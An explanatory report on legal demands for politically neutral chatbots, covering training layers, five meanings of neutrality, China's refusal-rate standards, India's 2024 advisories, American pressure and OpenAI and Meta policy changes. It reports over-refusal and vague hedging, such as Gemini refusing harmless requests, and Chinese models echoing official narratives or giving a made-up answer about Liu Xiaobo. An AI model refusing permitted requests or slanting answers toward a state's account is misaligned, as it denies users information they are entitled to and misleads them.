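# Political neutrality as a legal requirement for chatbots: effects on refusals, answers and safety

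## How a chatbot's refusals and answers are set, and what neutrality can mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written requests using a large language model, a statistical system that has learned patterns from a very large body of text. People also ask these products about politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. Several governments now want chatbots to be politically neutral, or to refuse fewer requests. Both demands are hard to define precisely, because different people control the several layers that produce a reply, and because "neutral" has at least five meanings that call for different replies.

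### Where an answer comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. Little of this text is political. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the raw-text documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

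The researchers then put statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models and compared the models' stances with those in the documents. The average correlation across the policy issues was 0.88, but there were only eight issues, and the correlation was not significant for one of the three model families. It also cannot establish that different text would have produced a different model. The results are still evidence against the idea that a company's staff add all of the political lean at the end. In the one family with a complete public record, the base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions.

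Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example conversations. People or another AI model then rate competing replies, and further training makes the model favour the kinds of reply that rate higher. Developers teach the model much of its refusing at this stage. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists training on collections of safety examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the usual methods. Post-training can also shape a model's political character. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for replies that fit written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. In the data that Ceron and colleagues examined, the post-training material contained less politics than the raw text, but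 its political content was more lopsided, with roughly 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the example conversations and 4.5 in the preference data.

Large developers write a behaviour specification that describes what the raters and rewards should aim for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a small set of rules that no customer can override and a much larger set of defaults, which apply unless the user or the business deploying the model asks for something different. Political objectivity is a default. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the model says no. OpenAI counts this as correct behaviour, but notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith),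 also makes balance the default and lets businesses that build on Claude alter it within limits.

Editing a specification does not by itself change a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave, and says that training may lag behind updates or teach something inconsistent with them.

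The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages, works faster because the model processes it anew in every conversation. Anthropic puts its guidelines on political even-handedness into the Claude app's system prompt and updates them regularly. It reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API need not adopt those guidelines, so two products running on the same model can answer the same political question differently.

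Some products also run separate filters that check the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block anything that matches a list or scores above a threshold. Fisher and colleagues point out that existing filters were built for safety and do poorly at scoring political bias. Users who get a refusal often cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

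A company can rewrite a system prompt, or change a filter's list or threshold, within a day. Changing what the model learned in post-training takes new data, computing time and another round of tests, and changing the raw training text means training a new model from the start. A government that gives a company a few days to fix a political answer should therefore expect a patch to the prompt or filter that leaves the model's underlying tendency in place.

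### Refusing, hedging, giving both sides and taking a side

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. A refusal can favour one side even though it states no opinion. OpenAI's Model Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", on the ground that silence supports the established account, and gives a refusal to describe the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 as an example of what a model should not do. If a model declines to criticise politicians of one party but criticises those of the other, the pattern is partisan even if each refusal is defensible alone.

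Hedging is subtler. The model replies, but with so many caveats or so little content that the user learns nothing. Askell and Carlsmith call deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" and treat them as a breach of honesty. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar behavior they call avoidance. For example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18. Even this kind of reply can favor one side. If the model also mentioned the share that schools currently receive, some readers would take the figure as an endorsement.

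A reply that gives both sides may resemble a hedge, since neither ends in a verdict, but it leaves the reader knowing the arguments.

A chatbot can take a side openly or through selective coverage. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls the first "personal political expression", where the model presents a political opinion as its own, and the second "asymmetric coverage", where it emphasizes one perspective and leaves out others although the user did not ask for a one-sided account. A persuasive essay that a user requested therefore isn't asymmetric coverage. Askell and Carlsmith also do not count it as the model's own assertion, because it is mutually understood to be persuasive writing. A screenshot of a partisan answer is thus weak evidence of bias unless it also shows the user's request, and preferably the system prompt.

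### Five meanings of neutrality

The simplest meaning of neutrality is **silence on contested political questions**. The standard objection, which Fisher and colleagues take from political philosophy, is that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Silence can also do direct harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

**Equal space for each side** means the model presents competing views at similar length, and someone has to decide which views count. Fisher and colleagues discuss a broader version, "reasonable pluralism", in which the model presents every reasonable viewpoint. They borrow the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A developer has to define it, because the model will include some views and omit others.

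**Equal treatment of matching requests**, or even-handedness, is judged by comparing pairs of replies. Anthropic tests it with pairs of requests that differ only in political side, and checks whether both get the same depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A chatbot would fail if it gave one party's health policy three careful paragraphs and the other's a few bullet points.

**Accuracy wherever it leads** means the reply follows the evidence, even when it favors one party. OpenAI's version, in its Model Spec, is to give views attention in proportion to both their acceptance and their evidential support. These criteria can conflict, because a widely held view can have weak support.

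Neutrality can be judged by **approval from people on both sides**, rather than from the text of a reply. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. For a question on which two groups disagree, s₁ and s₂ are the approval each group gives to a reply. The definition excludes any reply if another would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining replies form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral reply is the one on it with the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|.

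A hypothetical example shows why both steps are necessary. Suppose 20% of each group approves of a refusal, 65% of each group approves of a two-sided reply, and a one-sided reply gets approval from 80% of its own side and 30% of the other. The refusal is balanced, but the first step removes it because both groups approve of the two-sided reply more. The one-sided reply passes the first step because its own side approves of it most, but the second step removes it because it is less balanced than the two-sided reply. Stray and colleagues also point out that a refusal can have no slant and still fail.

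Now put one question to all five: should the minimum wage rise?

| Meaning of neutrality | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Silence | Decline to discuss it |
| Equal space | Give the case for a rise and the case against, at similar length |
| Equal treatment | Help a supporter and an opponent equally well, whatever form the help takes |
| Accuracy | Report what research finds about pay, jobs and prices, including where it is uncertain |
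| Approval from both sides | Give whichever reply supporters and opponents both rate highly, which only a survey can establish |

A flat refusal passes the test of silence, and it passes the test of equal treatment if the model also refuses the same request from the other side. It fails the other three tests. A persuasive essay for a higher minimum wage fails the tests of silence and equal space, but it passes the test of equal treatment if the model would write an equally persuasive essay against. A rule that every reply must contain both sides would forbid both essays, even though an even-handed model should be willing to write them.

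Giving each side equal space can make an answer about the economics of the minimum wage inaccurate. Suppose research showed that small rises eliminate almost no jobs and large rises eliminate many. An accurate answer would then favour supporters of a small rise and opponents of a large one, and an even split would misreport the findings in both cases. But research can't settle whether the wage *should* rise, because that depends on how to weigh better pay for some workers against lost work for others. OpenAI's model answer to a similar question, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, sets revenue and fairness against investment and capital flight, and gives no verdict.

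On such questions, equal space and approval may conflict little in practice. Stray and colleagues found that replies with one short paragraph for each side achieved balanced approval more often than any other type they tried. Their definition still makes neutrality depend on who is surveyed, so the same reply could pass in one country or year and fail in another.

### When equal space and accuracy conflict

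Giving opposing views equal space causes more trouble on questions of fact. The evidence that climate change is occurring is clear, although political opinion is divided. If a chatbot asked "Is climate change occurring?" gave half its reply to the view that it is not, a reader who knew nothing else would conclude that scientists are evenly split. The accurate answer is yes. Fisher and colleagues call the equal-space reply "both-sidesism", and OpenAI tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

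Approval ratings are not a reliable test of neutrality on factual questions, because people who doubt climate science may well give an accurate answer a low rating. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their definition of neutrality to disputes over values. They would test a chatbot's answer on whether to support carbon taxes, but not on whether the climate is changing.

That division is sensible, but most political questions mix the two, and somebody has to decide which parts are settled. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. OpenAI wants its models to take no stance on euthanasia but to say clearly that slavery is wrong. Few people would object to either example, but the cases between them are harder, because one side considers the matter settled and the other thinks it is biased to say so.

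This is much of why Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible. The political centre is itself a position, and the ideal of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance. They still think developers should pursue neutrality. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree and recommend choosing an approximation to suit the setting. A legal duty imposes one choice on everyone it covers, so it matters a good deal which meaning of neutrality the drafters intended.

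### How a government can act

The main ways a government can influence a chatbot's political answers include purchasing, consumer law and licensing. As a buyer, a government can set conditions for the AI it buys, as the White House did in July 2025 when it demanded "ideologically neutral" models from its contractors. Under consumer law, a regulator can pursue a company whose chatbot does not match what the company told its customers. In the United States, the main instrument for this is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under licensing, a company must get the state's permission before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the state can examine the chatbot's answers before granting it.

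The remaining route, jawboning, is informal pressure on a company to change what it publishes or permits, without a binding rule. Its effects are hard to trace. For example, Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement about even-handedness in the context of the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI", but Anthropic says the political traits in its training date from early 2024, before that administration took office.

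## 2023 and 2024: the first government rules on chatbot answers, in China and India

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI, and it chose licensing. Its main legal text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise its provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this filing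 in 2024. The think tank CEIAS puts the total at 611 by November 2025.

These rules don't specify how often a chatbot should refuse. For that, providers use TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released on 29 February 2024. Providers assess themselves against it and submit the report when they file. Some of the companies subject to the document helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu.

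### Two banks of questions

Under China's basic instruction, a chatbot must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, and must answer all other questions normally. This is narrower than the country's reputation for censorship might suggest. To test compliance, the provider builds two banks of questions.

The first bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the risks concern socialist core values. They include inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism, obscenity and "false and harmful information". The other nine are forms of discrimination. The provider must update this bank at least once a month.

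The second bank must also hold at least 500 questions, but these are ones the model should answer. They must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each topic. Many of these topics are close to those of the questions the model should refuse in the first bank, and the overlap is probably deliberate. If the standard tested only for missed refusals, a provider's safest course would be to block anything that mentioned ethnic minorities or the political system.

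The provider then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

| Hypothetical chatbot | Refusals among 300 must-refuse questions | Refusals among 300 must-answer questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 291 (97%) | 9 (3%) | Passes both |
| Cautious | 299 (99.7%) | 45 (15%) | Fails the second |
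| Permissive | 240 (80%) | 2 (0.7%) | Fails the first |
| Refuses everything | 300 (100%) | 300 (100%) | Fails the second |

The cautious chatbot has to stop refusing at least 30 of the must-answer questions while letting through no more than 14 additional must-refuse ones. A crude filter won't achieve this. Blocking every request containing the word "Xinjiang" would stop questions that incite separatism, but also questions about the region's customs and geography. The developer has to teach the model, or a more sophisticated filter, to distinguish between them.

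Failing a provision does not automatically keep a product off the market. The provider may run the assessment itself or hire another firm, and it records whether the service conforms to each provision. One failure changes the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met", and the provider must then explain the failure and how it plans to correct it. If the provider assesses itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility must sign the report, though the company's legal representative may sign in two capacities.

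A borderline provider can also pass by luck. Suppose its must-answer bank has 500 questions and the model refuses 30 of them, or 6%. About one in six random draws of 300 questions will contain 15 or fewer of those refusals, which is a pass, and the standard does not limit how often the provider may draw.

### Who writes the questions

A larger weakness is that the provider both writes the questions and marks the answers. "History" covers both the Tang dynasty and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and a provider can meet the minimum of 20 history questions using only uncontroversial topics like the Tang. It can put a question about Tiananmen Square in the must-refuse bank, as harm to the image of the state, or leave it out of both banks. The chatbot can then stay under the 5% ceiling in the test no matter how many ordinary historical questions it refuses in use. A regulator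 with its own list could just as easily fail almost any model by choosing harder questions.

The CAC seems to check models itself. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams auditing models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. So a company that passes its own test still has reason to guess what the regulator will ask.

Counting refusals also leaves out what the answers contain, which TC260 tests separately. The provider puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the replies must be free of 31 listed risks, including harm to the image of the state. If a chatbot refuses a question about China's political system, the refusal counts against the provider in the must-answer sample. A critical answer avoids that but may fail the content test, while a reply that repeats the official account passes both. The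 two tests together give developers a reason to make a chatbot answer sensitive questions in approved terms. Neither test measures political neutrality in any of the senses set out earlier.

### The 2025 national standard

The successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) leaves the minimum question bank sizes and both refusal thresholds unchanged but moves them to an appendix marked "for Reference". The main text keeps the general duty to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest, as well as the 90% requirement for safe content.

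The move probably gives providers some room to use other methods. It helps them little if they follow the appendix, because missing either of its refusal thresholds makes the whole item on model output "non-compliant". DeepSeek, which was not among the drafters in 2024, is listed as one for the new version.

Both banks must now cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates, whether text, images, audio or video. Under the 2024 text, a provider could have tested a bilingual chatbot only in Chinese. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the more stringent measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

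### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu tested nine models, four from China and five from the United States, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Thirty questions covered less sensitive topics, with information available on the censored search engine Baidu. The researchers generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals using a list of stock phrases and a length limit, which matched human judgments more than 90% of the time.

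When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The researchers also counted answers as "completely inaccurate" if they left out the key components of a correct answer. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and about 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

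BaiChuan thus refused most often but was no more inaccurate than the American models, while DeepSeek refused less and was inaccurate more often. Ranking the models by refusals alone would make DeepSeek look much more open than BaiChuan. Some of the inaccurate answers challenged the question. Others avoided the subject, such as when one model was asked about internet censorship and praised the government's lawful management of the internet. A few were made up, including one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

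DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate does not show that the company breached the 5% ceiling. Pan and Xu chose their questions largely because the government had censored the subjects, and DeepSeek could have put many of them in its must-refuse bank, which the ceiling does not cover. The other three Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260 published its thresholds, so the study is better evidence about Chinese political censorship in general than about the refusal targets' effect.

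In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, made its own comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST summarised the work in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The political part used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

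CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The gap was much wider in Chinese than in English. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI has a stake in these results. The Commerce Secretary announced them as proof that "American AI dominates", and the evaluators again chose the questions. Still, the finding is in the same direction as Pan and Xu's, and so is the result of a later test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These figures cannot be compared with the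 earlier DeepSeek rates because CAISI had since expanded its question set. According to NIST, CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covers five domains, all technical.

### Legal pressure or training data?

Chinese models might avoid political subjects because the law requires it, or because they were trained on censored text. Pan and Xu tried to separate these two explanations. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap was also smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are simply less capable or more likely to refuse questions in general.

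ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Interim Measures, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. The timing is another possible sign that regulation increases refusals. But ChatGLM was developed in academia, which could explain the difference just as well, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish a causal link between regulation and refusals.

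*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that governments' control of the media already affects models' output through the text they learn from. This effect is hard to separate from that of regulation, because Chinese law also governs training data. TC260 tells providers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, and to exclude from the training data any material that the state has blocked. A gap in a model's knowledge may therefore also be an effect of regulation.

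Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave each of ten models the same political requests and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution cannot explain.

The same models refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to criticise the government, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors likewise removed posts that could bring crowds together but left much harsh criticism online. The similarity suggests that the models learned a political distinction, but it does not show how. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's country of origin combines the effects of regulation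 with those of training data, architecture and the developer's choices.

Refusals also vary by country in models that no Chinese regulator licensed. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared refusals across countries with strict and permissive speech laws. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in Australia gave the same political prompts about ten countries to ten commercial models, most of them from American companies. The American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

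If refusal ceilings and content rules push developers toward approved answers, newer models should refuse less and advance the government's account more. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that interpret images, in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Their measure would detect official framing in an answer that called the photograph of the man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade", even though that answer isn't a refusal.

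The study was not designed to test the Chinese standard, and the four models differ in size and, in one case, in basic design. Prompting in Chinese also roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model the researchers tried, including the two from outside China, so the law cannot be the only cause. Still, the result seriously weakens the case for treating a falling refusal rate as evidence of openness, and a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

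### India's advisories of March 2024

India's government had no licensing system for chatbots when it first objected to a chatbot's political answer. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist" and listed several factors (Sahay, 2024). A screenshot appeared on X while Google was already facing American complaints about Gemini's image generator.

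Shortly afterwards, on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. It told them to ensure that their AI tools did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections, and to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Modi answer prompted the advisory.

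The permission requirement could have applied to almost any large language model, since all of them are unreliable to some degree. Start-ups protested that it would stifle them, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted that the advisory lacked uniform definitions for terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet".

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) attributes the change, presumably correctly, to industry's concerns. IAPP adds that platforms no longer had to submit status reports. An account on Mondaq describes the approval requirement as still in force for eight of the largest platforms, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, but the other legal commentaries describe it as removed. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) takes the quick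 reversal as a sign of the government's agility, though a company that had to plan a launch in those two weeks might have disagreed.

The revised advisory kept the instruction against bias (Khan, 2024, *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*), but it did not define which kind of bias it covered. Gemini had attributed the accusation to experts, so a defender could call its reply accurate. A critic could say that the reply gave too little space to Modi's supporters, or that a chatbot should not discuss the question at all. The ministry set no test questions or pass mark, so a platform had no way to demonstrate compliance, while an official could object to any single reply.

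On 12 March 2024, with a general election due to begin in April, Google announced that it was restricting which election-related queries Gemini would answer in India. The ministry's advisory does not fully explain this decision, because Google had said in December 2023 that it would limit such answers ahead of the 2024 elections. But the restriction was consistent with the advisory, and Google ran no regulatory risk by having Gemini refuse too much. China's standard counts a refusal against the provider when the question is in the must-answer bank, but the Indian advisory had no equivalent rule.

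## 2024 to mid-2025: American complaints of bias and the turn to fewer refusals

When the Modi screenshot appeared, Google already faced American complaints about Gemini's pictures. The company had added an image generator to the Gemini app early in February 2024. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reported that users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got a racially diverse group, and that some of the Founding Fathers of the United States were shown as non-white. Other users complained that Gemini refused to show white people at all. The pictures went viral, and on Thursday of the same week Google stopped the app from generating any images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

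### Two faults in Gemini

The next day, a senior vice president at Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which described two separate faults.

The feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2, and Google had tuned it so that a request for football players, for example, would produce people of various ethnicities. That is a reasonable default when the request leaves ethnicity open, but Google had not allowed for requests that specify it ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or imply it through a historical setting. The model had also become too cautious over time, refusing harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

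These faults need different fixes. A limit on refusals, like the one in China's standard, would have caught the excessive caution but not the images of diverse Nazi soldiers, because Gemini did not refuse to draw them.

Raghavan's explanation also does not account for part of the complaint. In his July 2025 executive order on federal AI purchases (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump cited a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. General caution should have produced refusals for every race. Perhaps much of the text celebrating white achievement comes from racist sources, so training against hateful content made the model more likely to refuse any request of this kind. Raghavan did not say whether this happened.

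Google first responded by making Gemini refuse all requests for pictures of people, whatever the user's politics, until it had improved the feature. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

Text chatbots had drawn similar complaints for longer. Early in 2023, a widely shared screenshot showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem praising Donald Trump, although it wrote one praising Joe Biden. This is better evidence of bias than a single partisan answer, because the two requests differ only in the name. However, a chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary, so one pair cannot show how often the difference occurs. It also does not show that anyone intended the difference. If human raters tend to mark down praise for a politician they associate with offensive remarks, the model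 can learn to avoid praising him without anyone writing a rule about him.

### Pressure from Washington

On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its opening section, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

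That phrase had no legal force of its own. Trump's order did not define bias or place any duty on companies. It required officials to review everything done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, revise two memoranda to federal agencies within 60 days, and write an action plan within 180 days. The plan's official goal, American dominance in AI, did not mention bias. The 180 days ended on 22 July 2025, and the White House demanded neutral models from contractors that month.

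On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to AI companies about what the committee calls "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies". He asked whether Biden's officials had pressed them to restrict lawful speech in their AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* counts 16 recipients and describes the demands as subpoenas. The committee's own list describes them only as requests for information and uses "subpoena" for other demands, such as one sent a week earlier to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

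A company that expects Congress to read its internal messages has a reason to review how its chatbot treats conservatives, even though Jordan was not asking for more neutral chatbots. Such demands can produce a lot of material. In a parallel inquiry into censorship by foreign governments, technology companies had handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Jordan wrote to ten companies about that inquiry in March 2026, including OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot.

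### Missouri's letters about a ranking

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had ranked Trump. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last and that another had refused to answer.

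Bailey told Microsoft to explain why Copilot had ranked Trump last, but Copilot probably had not done so. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last. Adi Robertson's article for The Verge, *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating*, reports that the group had recorded Copilot as the chatbot that refused, while Grok and DeepSeek put Trump first.

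Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, which covers false advertising and deception. His theory was that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a biased answer misleads the customer. He also suggested that biased output might cost a company its immunity under federal law, which protects platforms that carry other people's content. He asked each company:

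- whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone because of their politics;
- whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice;
- for all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response";
- for all documents explaining why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably.

Robertson points out that the third request could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its model, because developers routinely select and weight their training data.

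Bailey treated the ranking as a factual error. He pointed to Trump's move of the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. The chatbots had cited the slur "shylock" and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies*. These facts can all be accurate and still support opposite rankings, because the ranking depends on how much weight a president's policies deserve against his words and associates. A chatbot could have explained this and declined to give a single ranking, but Bailey also listed a refusal as a failure.

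Two law professors told Platformer that the companies could safely resist. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not threaten an investigation to change a product's answers about Trump. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a gun-rights group after a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop serving it. Missouri had itself sued over federal pressure on social media companies, and lost because it could not prove that the pressure had harmed the state.

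Evelyn Douek of Stanford added that the purpose of such letters may not be to win in court. Embarrassing internal emails are useful to a politician even if no case follows, and a company may find it cheaper to give way quietly. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. When Platformer published, Bailey had sent nothing to xAI, although Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". Bailey has since left office. The letters' main visible result was the companies' silence, which fits Douek's account but does not show that any company changed a model.

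### OpenAI's revision of February 2025

OpenAI had asked for objectivity before any of these official demands. In its first Model Spec, of May 2024, it asked models to offer no personal opinions, give the strongest reasoning for each significant view, and state clearly how much support each view has. It also said refusals should be one sentence long and "never be preachy". OpenAI had not yet used this version in training, but parts of it came from the company's existing instructions to raters.

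The revision of 12 February 2025 kept most of this and changed how models should approach contested subjects.

| | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics | Describe the significant views fairly | The same, and never avoid a topic only because it is controversial |
| Persuasion | "Don't try to change anyone's mind", but argue a side on request | Have no agenda, and persuade when the user asks |
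| Moral questions | No personal opinions | Usually no stance, but say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong |

The clearest practical difference is in how a model should respond to a user who holds a firm opinion. In 2024 OpenAI's example was a user who insists that the Earth is flat. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* reports that the model could reply that everyone is entitled to their beliefs and "I'm not here to persuade you!" In 2025 the user says "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and OpenAI lists an almost identical reply as a violation. Unlike the first user, the second has asked for an argument, but OpenAI had still stopped treating politely declining to argue as a safe answer.

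Some of the new examples look like replies to conservative complaints. In one, a user asks for only a yes or no on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI marks "yes" as the correct answer and a lecture on the question's complexity as a violation. Trump cited nearly the same scenario as evidence of bias five months later, in the order on federal purchases. In another, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI rejects a reply that urges critical reflection on the nation's history. Other examples have no obvious partisan use. The model should write a case that Stalin was a good leader, with a reminder of the millions of deaths, and should criticise OpenAI when asked.

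Neutral answers can displease people on both sides. TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* reports that the company wants ChatGPT to affirm both "Black lives matter" and "all lives matter", and then to give the context of each movement. OpenAI conceded that its approach may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

The new rule against avoiding topics is only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec, so a bank can still tell its customer-service chatbot to avoid politics. Some political uses stayed forbidden. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an independent comparison of the versions, lists a rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

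OpenAI published no refusal rates with the revision. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports "significant improvements" over its best system of May 2024 on a set of difficult test requests, which cover the whole Model Spec, not only politics. OpenAI thinks most of the gain came from better training and some perhaps from the new policies.

### Meta's figures for Llama 4

Meta did publish numbers. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download, and Meta, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), included three political results:

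- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.
- The proportion of "unequal response refusals" was below 1% on a set of debated questions. Meta did not define the term, but it presumably means that the model answered one side's request and refused the other's.
- Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

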